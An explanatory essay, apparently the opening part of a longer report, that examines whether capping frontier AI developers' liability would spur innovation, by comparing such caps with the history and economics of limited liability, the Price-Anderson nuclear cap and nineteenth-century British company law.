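# Does Capping AI Developers' Liability Spur Innovation? Evidence from the History of Limited Liability

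## What does limited liability limit, and how does a cap on a developer's liability differ?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested, whatever the company owes. If someone pays $1,000 for shares in a company that later collapses with billions in debt, she loses her $1,000, but the company's creditors cannot take her savings or her house. *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2000) dates the modern form of the rule, open to any registered company without a special government grant, to about 1850 in the United States and 1855 in England. Many writers have credited it with much of the economic growth that followed.

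Because of that reputation, advocates of capping or removing the liability of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can cite limited liability as a precedent. But limited liability protects the owners' money, whereas a cap protects the company's. Explaining why that difference matters requires some legal terms.

### Companies, creditors and torts

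A company is legally separate from its owners. It can hold property, sign contracts, borrow money and be sued in its own name. Its owners are its shareholders, called stockholders in American statutes, who put in money in return for a share of its earnings.

Anyone the company owes money is a creditor. A bank that lends to it is a voluntary creditor, because the bank chose to deal with the company and could ask for collateral, charge a higher interest rate or refuse the loan. A family whose house burns down because of the company's faulty battery become involuntary creditors once the company owes them compensation. They did not choose to deal with the company and had no chance to set terms.

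The family's claim is in tort, the branch of law that lets people sue for compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract. Usually the claim succeeds only if the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. For some activities the law instead applies strict liability, which *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) describes, in the case of pollution, as liability regardless of intent or negligence. If a chemical leaks from a tank that the company inspected as carefully as anyone could, the neighbors bear the loss under a negligence rule, while the company bears it under strict liability.

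These standards determine whether the company owes anything. Limits on liability then affect how much of the debt anyone has to pay. So where negligence is the standard, a cap helps only companies that a court has found careless, or that would rather settle than risk such a finding. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, although it may still have to pay legal fees to prove it.

### What the owners can lose

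Limited liability is one of several rules that governments have tried. Under unlimited liability, owners must pay the company's unpaid debts from their own wealth, and how the law divides those debts among them matters a great deal. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* with a hotel company. A wealthy investor holds 5 percent of the shares, and two hoteliers with almost no money hold the rest. A fire causes damage that exceeds the company's assets by $200 million. If liability is "joint and several", each owner is liable for the whole shortfall, so the victims can collect all $200 million from the investor. She may then ask the hoteliers for their share, but they have little to give her. If liability is pro rata, each owner owes only in proportion to her shares, so the investor owes $10 million and the victims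 go without most of the rest.

Double liability falls between these rules and the modern one. From 1865 to 1937, when a federally chartered American bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment, and the official winding up the bank could charge them up to the same amount again (Tufts and Tufts, 2021, *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*). Before Congress adopted this rule, Vermont and Connecticut gave bank owners limited liability, while neighboring New Hampshire and Rhode Island held them liable without limit.

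Suppose the hotel investor paid $3 million for her shares, their full face value. Under limited liability, the fire costs her $3 million. Her greatest possible loss rises to $6 million under double liability, $13 million under pro rata liability, and $203 million under joint and several liability.

Limited liability is now the ordinary rule for corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its charter says otherwise or the debts arise from their own acts. Limited liability is therefore a default, which founders could give up if they thought lenders or customers would reward them for it. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the owners' wealth when owners have misused the company, for instance to commit fraud. Investors in large companies face little risk of this. Weinstein cites a survey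 by the law professor Robert Thompson that found no case of a court piercing the veil to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

A company whose owners have limited liability still owes its victims full compensation and must pay until its assets run out.

### Four protections that people run together

Limited liability for owners is one of four protections that often go by similar names. Another protects a parent company that puts a business into a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it holds. The parent then has a shareholder's protection from the subsidiary's debts. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a general principle of corporate law in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In that case, the federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up waste from a chemical plant that its defunct subsidiary, Ott Chemical, had run. The trial court held CPC liable,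 partly because it had picked Ott's directors and placed its own people in Ott's top jobs. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because ordinary control of a subsidiary does not make a parent liable. A parent is liable if a court can pierce the veil, or if the parent itself managed the plant's waste disposal or its compliance with environmental rules.

On the day of the decision, the head of the Department of Justice's environment division welcomed it as a reaffirmation that polluters should pay (*Statement by Lois J. Schiffer*, 1998). But Akey and Appel point out that it made parent companies safer from liability in parts of the country where appeals courts had applied broader tests, such as whether the parent could control the subsidiary.

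The usual justification for limited liability, that small savers would not otherwise risk money on businesses they cannot supervise, is weaker for parent companies, which can supervise their subsidiaries. *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998), a survey article in an encyclopedia, reports one scholar's argument that the rule was never meant for corporate shareholders, because American companies gained the power to own shares in one another only after limited liability was established.

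A liability cap is a legal limit on what the company itself must pay for harm, even when it could pay more. An immunity is in effect a cap of zero, and a safe harbor frees a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The best-known American cap is in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the industry's liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion, made up of $500 million of insurance on the damaged site and as much as $165.9 million from each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. Congress would have to decide on any payment beyond that.

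In return for this cap, reactor owners must carry the insurance, help pay for one another's accidents and, after a severe release of radiation, waive most of their legal defenses. Victims of a small utility's accident might well collect more from the common fund than the utility could have paid alone. A cap without such a fund doesn't give victims this benefit.

A government indemnity leaves the victims' claim in place but changes who pays it. The Price-Anderson Act lets the Department of Energy indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, so the Treasury would ultimately pay for an accident there, up to $16.6 billion. Contractors still face penalties for breaking safety rules. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the act combines an indemnity with a cap. Owners need at most $74 million of insurance, the federal government pays for damage above the required insurance, and total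 liability is capped at $560 million.

### A company with $10 billion causes $50 billion of harm

Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and no debts, and its product causes $50 billion of harm for which it is liable. The table shows who pays under each arrangement. The subsidiary case assumes that the company had put the product into a separate company holding $2 billion. The indemnity case assumes that the government pays everything above the cap.

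| Rule | Victims collect | Who pays them | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, with owners rich enough to pay | $50 billion | Company $10 billion, owners $40 billion | None |
| Limited liability for owners | Up to $10 billion | Company | $40 billion |
| Dangerous product in a $2 billion subsidiary | Up to $2 billion | Subsidiary | $48 billion |
| $1 billion cap on the company | $1 billion | Company | $49 billion |
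| $1 billion cap with a government indemnity | $50 billion | Company $1 billion, taxpayers $49 billion | None |

Under limited liability, the victims take everything the company has and its shares become worthless. Under the cap, they collect $1 billion from a company that could have paid $10 billion, and the other $9 billion stays in the business for its owners' benefit.

If the company had borrowed, the victims might not recover the full $10 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that in an American bankruptcy, tort victims are paid after lenders who hold collateral and share what remains with the other creditors. Secured loans of $4 billion would leave $6 billion for everyone else. Victims may also settle for less to avoid the delay and risk of a trial. In one of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples, a company worth $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, and its victims accept $2.5 billion.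 Recovery also depends on what the assets are worth when the victims collect, which may be well below their value just before the disaster.

The two rules differ even more when the harm is smaller. If the company causes $5 billion of harm, limited liability changes nothing because the company can pay in full, but a $1 billion cap still leaves the victims $4 billion short. In general, if *H* is the harm, *A* the company's assets and *C* the cap, victims can collect the smaller of *H* and *A* under limited liability, and the smallest of *H*, *A* and *C* once there is a cap. Limited liability therefore reduces what victims can collect only when the harm exceeds the company's assets, while a cap set below those assets reduces it whenever the harm exceeds the cap.

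The largest companies gain the most from a cap. A start-up with $200 million in assets gets nothing from a $1 billion cap until it grows, because limited liability already keeps its owners' losses within those assets. A company with $500 billion would almost never exhaust its assets, so limited liability does little for its owners in tort cases, but a $1 billion cap would spare it nearly the whole cost of a major accident. Carney reports from the research literature that shareholders of large firms have less to gain from limited liability in tort than shareholders of small ones, because large firms are less likely to become insolvent.

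The owners of AI developers already have limited liability, as shareholders of corporations generally do. Current proposals to limit what developers themselves must pay would protect the companies too. In the table, the historical change from unlimited to limited liability is the step from the first row to the second, and a cap is the step from the second row to the fourth. A study that finds more investment after the first step has not measured the effect of a cap.

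### Two claims to test

Supporters of limited liability say that it raised investment. Weinstein gives the conventional account: without it, people would not have put money into businesses they barely controlled, and companies could never have grown so far beyond their founders' own wealth. Supporters of industry caps make a similar claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the Price-Anderson cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Carney goes further and writes that the industry needed the Price-Anderson Act to raise capital. Both accounts of the nuclear cap are plausible, but neither includes a comparison showing how much investment there would have been without it.

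In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) argues that limited liability in tort steers money into excessively risky projects and passes their costs to victims and the government. Decades earlier, Hansmann and Kraakman concluded more cautiously that defenders of limited liability in tort now carried the burden of proof. They would keep the rule for creditors who contract with a company, since those creditors can charge for the risk. Much of the serious dispute is therefore about involuntary creditors, who would include bystanders harmed by an AI system.

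Limits on liability might raise investment because they shift losses to other people. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that such limits can make a hazardous company worth owning even when it costs society more than it produces. Evidence of higher investment would not settle whether the limits spur innovation, since investors can also put their money into more of what already exists.

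## How could limiting liability raise investment, and how could it only move the losses?

When a company fails owing more than it has, somebody bears the loss, and limiting liability only changes who. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) acknowledge this early in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, the article that set off much of the modern debate. Investment can still rise, for two different reasons. The people who now bear the loss may be able to do so at lower cost, so good projects get funding they would otherwise have lacked. Or those people may have had no say in taking on the risk, and owners invest because somebody else pays when things go wrong.

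### What owners no longer have to watch

A company that needs more money than its founders have must raise the rest from people who will never run the company. If these investors could lose all their personal wealth to the company's debts, each would have reason to watch the managers closely. Most would lack the expertise, and thousands of people watching the same managers would largely duplicate one another's work. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability lets such investors sensibly stay passive, because each can lose only a known amount.

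Under joint and several liability, owners would also have to watch one another. An investor facing the same risk as the one in Hansmann and Kraakman's hotel fire example would want to know how rich her fellow owners were, and to stop them from giving away their assets or selling their shares to someone poorer.

Share trading would suffer for the same reason. Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull pointed out in 1980 that a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, since the rich buyer would be more likely to have to pay the company's debts. The share would then have no single market price. Easterbrook and Fischel add that takeovers would become harder. The buyer of a badly run company is typically much richer than the shareholders who sell to it, so it would take on more risk than they gave up, and bad managers would be safer in their jobs.

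Diversification, or spreading money over many companies, normally makes an investor safer, but joint and several liability could make it riskier. Suppose each company has a 0.1 percent chance per year of failing with debts large enough to ruin any of its shareholders, and the failures are unrelated. Someone who owns shares in one company then has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year, while someone who owns shares in 50 has a chance of nearly 5 percent. Under limited liability, an investor with 50 equal stakes loses at most 2 percent of her portfolio to any one failure.

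Limited liability could encourage innovation by helping shareholders diversify. Easterbrook and Fischel give new product development as an example of a venture with widely varying results. Managers can take on such a venture whenever its average return justifies the cost, because shareholders' other holdings offset the loss if it fails. If a failure could ruin the shareholders, they would want managers to reject even projects that were worthwhile on average.

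Much of this is a case against joint and several liability. If each owner owes only in proportion to her shares (pro rata liability), her risk no longer depends on anyone else's wealth, and Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a share then has the same expected value for practically every buyer. *Limited liability and shares' pricing*, which applies a standard model of how investors price risk, also concludes that pro rata liability would work as well as limited liability for pricing and trading shares. The one loss Hansmann and Kraakman admit is that large stakes in risky companies would become less attractive, so fewer investors would own enough to make supervising the managers worthwhile. The savings on monitoring may not explain the history, since Smart, in *On limited liability and the development of capital markets*, finds that they don't account for several features of nineteenth-century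 Britain.

Shareholders of a modern corporation already have all these advantages, so supporters of caps need a different argument.

### Lenders can charge for the risk

Even the move from unlimited to limited liability may have changed less than it seems to, because lenders can charge more interest. Suppose a bank lends a company $1 million for a year, safe loans pay 4 percent, and the company has a 2 percent chance of collapsing with nothing left. If rich owners stand behind the debt, the bank charges 4 percent and always gets $1.04 million back, from the company or from the owners. If the owners have limited liability, a bank that cares about its average return charges about 6.1 percent. It then receives about $1.061 million 98 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, which again averages $1.04 million. The owners are now protected, but they have paid the bank the full cost of that protection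 through the higher interest.

*The Economist* made a similar argument in 1854, the year before England made limited liability generally available. Weinstein recounts that it thought the change unnecessary because companies could get any benefits by contract. By 1926 it ranked the inventor of limited liability with Watt and Stephenson. Weinstein himself initially hypothesized that California's switch to limited liability in 1931 would affect neither share values nor the rate at which people formed companies.

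Easterbrook and Fischel reply that the exchange is not exactly even. Some creditors can judge particular risks better than shareholders can. A bank that lends to several companies in an industry may know more than any small shareholder about whether a new plant makes sense. A lender with collateral may need to check only the collateral. Sharing the risk of failure between owners and lenders can therefore make it cheaper to raise money, and a standard legal rule saves companies from negotiating the terms with every creditor.

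Yet they conclude that the legal rule matters "probably not much" where companies can contract and insure freely. They make an exception for the nineteenth century, when insurance was less developed. They believe limited liability was crucial then to the growth of large corporations with public shareholders. Their theory is consistent with a large effect in that period and a small one today.

They also treat the survival of limited liability as evidence that it works. Lenders to small companies often demand personal guarantees from the owners, so the rule is easy to contract around. Lenders to large companies seldom do this, which suggests that the rule suits both sides. That inference is reasonable for lenders, but it doesn't extend to accident victims, who never had the chance to contract around the rule. LoPucki adds that American states adopted limited liability to attract businesses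 or avoid losing them, and did so before tort liability expanded in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Accident victims set no price

A family living beside a chemical plant cannot charge the owner more because the plant is dangerous. Easterbrook and Fischel call this a real cost of limited liability. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how safety is affected when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because he loses $30,000 either way.

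Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a $0.5 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size, would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But a company with only $10 million in assets can pay at most $10 million, so its expected payment would fall only from $0.2 million to $0.1 million. It would spend $0.5 million to save $0.1 million, so it skips the precaution.

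In general, a precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm *H* by *d* is worth taking for society when *d* × *H* exceeds *c*. A strictly liable company instead compares *c* with *d* × *L*, where *L* is the most it could have to pay. In the example, the precaution is worth its cost only to companies with at least $50 million to lose.

Negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability. If courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing. It saves its entire expected liability of 2 percent of *L*, so an *L* of $25 million is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Shavell proves more generally that negligence keeps companies careful at asset levels where strict liability would not. His model assumes that courts can tell what reasonable care is and whether the company took it. But because careful companies pay nothing for the harm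 that remains under negligence, they may do too much of a dangerous activity, however rich they are.

The same arithmetic applies to caps. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, treat limited assets and legal caps as one problem, because either limits what the injurer pays. Under strict liability with a $10 million cap, a company with $500 billion would value the precaution at $0.1 million, just like the company with $10 million. A $1 billion cap would change nothing in this example, because the harm is smaller than that.

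A low cap may make a company even less careful than a lack of assets would. A company that cannot pay its victims goes bankrupt, and its managers may lose their jobs, while a rich company with a low cap pays the capped amount and stays in business.

Limited liability can lead a company to skip entirely the precautions that make an accident smaller, such as lifeboats. Suppose that the company cannot change the 2 percent chance of an accident but can spend $0.5 million to reduce the harm from $100 million to $40 million. This lowers the expected harm by $1.2 million. A company with $50 million could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it does better without the precaution, because its expected payment is then $1 million, against $0.8 million plus the $0.5 million cost with it. By Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, the company needs $65 million before the precaution is worth its cost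 to the company. Below that level it spends nothing on making accidents smaller, because it gains nothing from reducing the part of the harm that it could not pay for. Such a company may also spend too much on preventing accidents, since each one costs it more than it would have with the precaution.

Limits also affect which businesses exist. Suppose the business in the earlier example makes $1 million a year before any liability. Even with the precaution that halves the probability of harm, it costs society $1.5 million a year ($1 million of expected harm and $0.5 million for the precaution), so a company that had to pay in full would not start it. A company with only $10 million would start it, skip the precaution, expect to pay $0.2 million a year and keep $0.8 million. Its neighbors would bear the other $1.8 million of expected harm without compensation. Investment would rise, but society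 would lose $1 million a year, the $2 million of expected harm less the $1 million the business makes.

Owners can also gain by keeping each company small. In Hansmann and Kraakman's example, a taxi firm that buys another cab adds to the assets that the victims of any of its cabs could claim, so the industry may end up with too many firms, each too small. Parent companies can use subsidiaries to limit what victims can claim in much the same way. LoPucki describes how a parent can take a subsidiary's profits as dividends, let it fail if there is an accident, and start again.

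### How far insurance helps

Easterbrook and Fischel think insurance shrinks this problem. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but managers depend on one company for their jobs, so those who fear bankruptcy have reason to insure it for more than its assets are worth. The insurer can then charge a dangerous company higher premiums, which victims cannot do.

Companies may still buy too little insurance, as Shavell's example shows. Full insurance against the $100 million accident would cost at least $2 million a year without the precaution, but the company with $10 million expects to pay only $0.2 million if it stays uninsured. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on victims. A senior underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that a third of its ordinary business policies covered about $300,000 per accident, another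 third about $500,000, and the rest about $1 million. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that companies facing extremely large losses may choose not to insure, and that the policies available exclude very large losses. Insurance therefore works well for ordinary risks such as delivery truck accidents, but poorly for catastrophes unless governments require companies to hold enough assets or cover, remedies that Shavell (2005) analyzes.

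Managers who worry too much about their jobs may be more careful than society would want, and a liability cap could correct this. Hansmann and Kraakman find this argument implausible for harms discovered ten or twenty years later, when the managers responsible have usually left.

### Could the law make owners pay?

Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders liable, in proportion to their shares, for tort claims that the company cannot pay. They think ordinary investors could bear this because even a catastrophe would seldom leave unpaid claims of more than about five times the company's value. If claims reached that level, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, and an institution with 0.2 percent of its assets there would owe 1 percent of its assets. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling at the first bad news, the debt would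 fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came earlier.

Hansmann and Kraakman reject the objection that making scattered shareholders pay deters nobody because they do not control managers. They consider a company that has $2 billion and causes $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from paying the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, which comes out of the value of their shares. Applied consistently, the objection would abolish tort liability for large companies. Likewise, anyone who defends a liability cap by saying that shareholders are innocent has to explain why they should lose anything at all.

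Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, accepted the aim of unlimited liability for the sake of argument but replied that markets would defeat it. Shares in dangerous companies would move to owners whom victims could not reach, such as foreigners outside the power of American courts, or small shareholders who owed too little to be worth pursuing. Companies could also raise money with securities that behave like shares but legally are not. Investment banks could set up funds that held a dangerous company's stock and passed on the returns to investors without the liability.

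Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, answered each of these objections. Courts could treat disguised shares as shares, and shareholders who refused to pay could be charged the cost of collection. In dangerous industries, the law could require at least 60 percent of shareholders to be within reach of American courts unless the company bought a great deal of insurance. They admitted that the 60 percent figure was arbitrary and that the scheme might cost more than it was worth. But they noticed that their critics had stopped arguing that stock markets would collapse without limited liability and now questioned whether anyone could collect the money. The record of double liability for American bank shareholders is mixed, with Carney reporting that receivers collected 50.8 percent of what they demanded.

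LoPucki now favors a narrower proposal, which he credits to the law professor Nina Mendelson. Only those who control a company would have unlimited liability, so nobody would have to sue hundreds of thousands of small shareholders. Foreign controllers would have to accept the authority of American courts to do business in the United States. Other shareholders could still diversify, and the liability would fall on the people best able to reduce the danger.

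### The best case for a cap

So far, we have assumed that the owners of a business receive all of its benefits. Shavell's test for whether an activity is worth doing makes the same assumption, because it compares the injurer's benefit with the expected harm. But inventions often help people who never pay the inventor. Economists call these benefits positive spillovers, and they are the best argument for capping liability.

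Suppose a project is worth $1 million to its maker and $3 million to others, with $2 million of expected harm. If the maker must pay for all the harm, it expects to lose $1 million and drops the project, even though society would have gained $2 million. Full liability makes the maker too cautious because it must pay for the harm it does to others but isn't paid for the good it does them. A cap can correct this by letting the maker avoid paying for part of the harm.

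The cap may still be a poor way to do it. Suppose again that the $2 million expected loss comes from a 2 percent chance of a $100 million loss, and that the maker could halve that chance by spending $0.5 million. If it did, society would gain $2.5 million. The table compares four ways of treating the project, in millions of dollars a year. The grant in the table is $0.6 million, just enough to make the project worthwhile for its maker.

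| Rule | What the maker does | Maker | Others who benefit | Victims | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | Drops the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability, $40 million cap | Builds, skips the precaution | +0.2 | +3.0 | −1.2 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Negligence, no cap | Builds, takes the precaution | +0.5 | +3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Strict liability, no cap, with a grant | Builds, takes the precaution | +0.1 | +3.0 | 0 | −0.6 | +2.5 |

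Under strict liability, the maker in this example builds only if the cap is below $50 million and takes the precaution only if it is above $50 million, so no level of the cap leads it to do both. With other numbers, some caps could achieve both, but the conflict is general, because a cap makes projects more attractive by weakening the reason to be careful. Under negligence, the project needs no cap if courts judge care accurately, though a maker that expected courts to make mistakes might still want one.

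A cap also gives the same help to projects that leave society worse off. If the project were worth only $0.2 million to others, the maker would still build it under the $40 million cap, and society would lose $0.8 million. The help depends on how much harm lies above the cap, regardless of how much the project benefits others, so legislators would need some idea of how large the spillovers are. Carney writes that there is no way to measure the balance between the good and the harm that companies do to outsiders. He accepts that caps may prove efficient for new industries with huge and uncertain possible liabilities, but says this is hard to know beforehand.

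Carney also reports an argument for limits that does not depend on spillovers. Mass harms often come from dangers that nobody foresaw, and the law professor Alan Schwartz contends that liability cannot deter those, except perhaps by making companies too cautious. Where that is true, a cap does little to reduce safety. But the victims are hurt just as badly, and the cap would also cover dangers the company did foresee.

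### Signs that tell the accounts apart

These accounts make different predictions about things that researchers can observe.

| Account | Investment | Care | Credit terms | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability saves monitoring and lets owners diversify | Rises, in safe industries too | Changes little | Lenders charge more, but companies raise money more cheaply overall | Lenders, who charge for it |
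| Lenders adjust their prices | Stays the same | Stays the same | Higher interest cancels the owners' gain | Lenders, who charge for it |
| Limits move losses to victims | Rises most in dangerous industries | Falls | Higher interest does not cancel the owners' gain | Victims and the government |
| A cap rescues projects with large spillovers | Rises in new products that benefit many others | May fall | Capped companies borrow more cheaply | Victims, unless someone else pays them |

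Higher investment fits three of the four rows, so a study that measures only investment cannot distinguish between them. Interest rates help test whether lenders adjust their prices, but they provide little evidence about victims, who have no price to adjust. Distinguishing useful investment from a transfer of losses requires evidence about how much care firms take and about unpaid claims.

Care is the hardest of these to measure when disasters are rare. A company that skips the precaution in the example averages two accidents per century instead of one, and nobody could detect that difference from a decade of its records. Researchers therefore have to pool data from many companies, count smaller and more frequent accidents, or look at what companies spend on safety.

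## Did limited liability set off industrial growth in Britain and the United States?

In 1911 Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, called the limited liability corporation the "greatest single discovery of modern times" and ranked it above steam and electricity. Smart quotes him as an effusive example of the view, which many historians came to share, that limited liability brought about industrial growth by letting factories and railways raise money from outside investors.

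Limited liability laws cannot have set off Britain's Industrial Revolution, which began in the middle of the eighteenth century, about a hundred years before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855 and 1856. The laws could still have made later growth faster, and economic historians have tested that claim in several ways.

### What Parliament changed

Before 1855, a British company could get limited liability only through a charter, a special permission from the Crown or Parliament. Vuillemey (2023), in *The Origins of Limited Liability*, explains that governments restricted this privilege because a company could use it to deceive investors or the public. They gave it mostly to companies that built public works, such as canals and later railways, so many of the projects that most needed strangers' money already had limited liability. Parliament extended limited liability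 to other companies in four steps.

| Act | What it changed | Owners' liability |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 | Companies could register instead of seeking a charter | Still unlimited |
| Limited Liability Act 1855 | Registered companies with at least 25 shareholders could limit their owners' liability | Limited, if the company chose |
| Joint Stock Companies Act 1856 | Any seven people could form a limited company, except in banking and insurance | Limited, if the company chose |
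| Companies Act 1862 | Brought the earlier acts together and simplified them | Limited, if the company chose |

Vuillemey counted the ordinary stocks that began trading on the London Stock Exchange each year to see what difference each act made. The average was about 12 a year before 1844, 19 a year between 1844 and 1862, and 69 a year from then until his count ends in 1870. The first rise followed the 1844 act, which did not limit liability. New listings showed no marked change after the acts of 1855 and 1856, which introduced limited liability. The larger rise came after 1862, by which time most companies had been able to adopt limited liability for six years.

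Other events help explain both jumps. A railway boom began in the 1840s, and railways made up about 40 percent of the ordinary stocks traded in London between 1844 and 1861. The second jump came during a general boom that ended in 1866, when the London finance house Overend & Gurney failed. The simpler registration procedures of 1862 may have helped too, but they didn't change what most owners could lose.

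Few of the companies that came to the London market were manufacturers. Vuillemey's list of the ten most common industries includes banks, railways, mines, insurers and gas companies, but no branch of manufacturing. His figures imply that banks alone accounted for about a quarter of the growth in the number of ordinary stocks from 1844–61 to 1862–70. His data leave out companies whose shares did not trade in London, so they could miss smaller manufacturers that raised money locally.

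### Who took up the offer

English firms were slow to adopt limited liability, which suggests that unlimited liability had not been holding them back. Vuillemey cites the historian J. B. Jefferys, who estimated that by 1885 only 10 percent of "important" English firms had adopted limited liability, thirty years after they first could.

Most of those firms were probably family businesses and partnerships with little need for outside shareholders. Smart studied joint-stock companies, which had more to gain from limited liability. They had several outside investors, whom limited liability was supposed to reassure. These companies had registered under the 1844 act with unlimited liability, and after 1856 they had to register again and choose whether to keep it. Of the 482 English companies in his sample, 310 (nearly two-thirds) kept unlimited liability and 172 gave it up.

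Many companies that limited their owners' liability still left them liable for more than they had paid in. The law allowed investors to pay only a fraction of a share's face value and let the company demand the rest later. An investor who had paid £10 on a £50 share could still lose another £40. Jefferys found that companies used these unpaid amounts to show lenders that they were sound, and that they set high share prices partly to attract wealthy investors who could judge the business for themselves. The British reform therefore often replaced unlimited liability with a fixed extra liability, so the companies that adopted it are weaker evidence about full limited liability than their name suggests.

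The clearest evidence linking the reform to innovation comes from Smart, who reports that companies selling new products or using new processes often chose limited liability, while established industries such as textiles were less willing to, even though they also needed more capital. Nobody has measured how many of the new ventures would have gone ahead without it.

The historian H. A. Shannon, as summarized by Smart, found that about a third of the roughly 20,000 companies formed between 1856 and 1883 never really began business, and only 8 percent still existed in 1929. Some of the failures were honest experiments and others were frauds, but Shannon's totals do not separate the two.

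### Why safe companies might have stayed away

Smart explains the slow uptake by assuming that lenders could not tell safe companies from risky ones. Suppose safe companies fail 2 percent of the time, risky ones fail 20 percent of the time, and a failed company repays nothing. Each company wants to borrow £1 million for a project that brings in £1.176 million on average. If the project succeeds, it brings in £1.2 million for a safe company and £1.47 million for a risky one. Risk-free loans pay 4 percent.

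A lender who could tell the companies apart would charge the safe one about 6.1 percent interest and the risky one 30 percent. A lender who can't has to charge them the same rate. If half of the limited companies asking for loans are safe, the lender breaks even at about 16.9 percent, which is far too much for the safe companies and far too little for the risky ones.

A safe company with rich owners can do better by keeping unlimited liability, offering its owners' wealth as security and borrowing at 4 percent. Each safe company that does this leaves a riskier group behind, so lenders charge the remaining limited companies more. Once fewer than about 37 percent of them are safe, the interest rate passes 20 percent. Safe companies without rich owners then drop worthwhile projects, because they would owe more than the £1.2 million they could earn. Only risky limited companies remain, and they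 pay 30 percent.

Lenders' pessimism alone can also cause this. If lenders start out assuming that limited companies are bad risks and charge them 30 percent, the safe companies stay away and the lenders turn out to be right. Nosal and Smart (2007) call this a "development trap" in *Limited liability and the development of capital markets*.

In this model, Britain's earlier success made the trap more likely, because owners who had saved their profits could avoid borrowing as limited companies. Smart suggests this may help explain why British productivity grew more slowly late in the century, although he notes that historians dispute the slowdown. According to figures he cites, the number of corporations grew by 400 percent in England between 1863 and 1890 and by almost 1,400 percent in the United States.

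The model predicts that limited companies should fail more often than unlimited ones. In Smart's sample, 24 percent of limited companies and 12 percent of unlimited ones had closed by 1864. But nearly a third of the limited companies were in mining or manufacturing, where failure was common under either rule, compared with 13 percent of the unlimited ones. Based on Smart's figures, about 19 percent of the limited companies would have closed if they had been spread across industries like the unlimited ones. When he also allowed for size and how recently each company had started, the difference remained statistically clear only in trade and commerce.

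Even that difference has two possible explanations. Owners who knew their company was shaky may have chosen limited liability, or limited liability may have made owners more willing to gamble or to close the business. Smart says his data cannot distinguish between the two. A simpler explanation for the slow uptake is that many British firms could grow from their own profits and had little need for new shareholders. If so, most of them did not need limited liability.

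### Did savers want it more than companies did?

Vuillemey argues that savers were the main force behind the British reforms, because they were growing richer and had too few safe places to put their money. The British government had borrowed heavily during the Napoleonic Wars, mostly by selling consols, bonds with no fixed repayment date. After the wars ended in 1815, it stopped issuing consols and sometimes bought them back. Government debt fell from about 200 percent of national income in the 1820s to less than 75 percent in 1870, while private wealth kept rising. Shares in unlimited companies were a poor substitute because passive savers could not safely hold them.

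If companies had been competing for scarce savings, Vuillemey reasons, interest rates would have risen and Britain would have borrowed abroad. Instead, the yield on consols (British government bonds) fell from about 5 percent in the early 1800s to about 3 percent by mid-century. Britain's net foreign assets rose from about 2 percent of national income in 1815 to more than 60 percent in the 1860s. Witnesses before the Mercantile Laws Commission of 1854 complained that there were too few investments for the available money, and most industrialists the commission surveyed opposed limited liability.

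This evidence shows that Britain had plenty of savings, but companies may still have been short of money. On the standard account, unlimited liability kept savings from reaching them. A saver who would not risk her house on a cotton mill might buy government bonds or foreign railway shares instead, so bond yields would fall and money would go abroad while the mill lacked funds. The industrialists' opposition is ambiguous too, since, as Smart notes, owners of established firms may have liked a rule that made it harder for competitors to raise money.

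Vuillemey also compared yearly changes between 1800 and 1862. When the government issued fewer consols, their yields tended to fall and more foreign securities began trading in London. He has only about 60 yearly observations, which he groups into seven decades to judge how far chance could explain the results. Using so few groups often makes findings look more certain than they are. He also counts Irish companies as foreign, although Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, and these companies made up a large share of the foreign stocks early in the century.

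Vuillemey's most direct test compares companies founded between 1862 and 1865 with those founded in the four years before. Relative to the market, shares in the later group had returned about 13 percentage points less after one year and about 22 points less after three. Nearly 90 percent of the earlier companies were still trading at age four, against fewer than 70 percent of the later ones. Vuillemey concludes that savers desperate for places to invest overpaid for weak companies. If the reform had helped good companies that were short of money, he argues, the later group should have done well.

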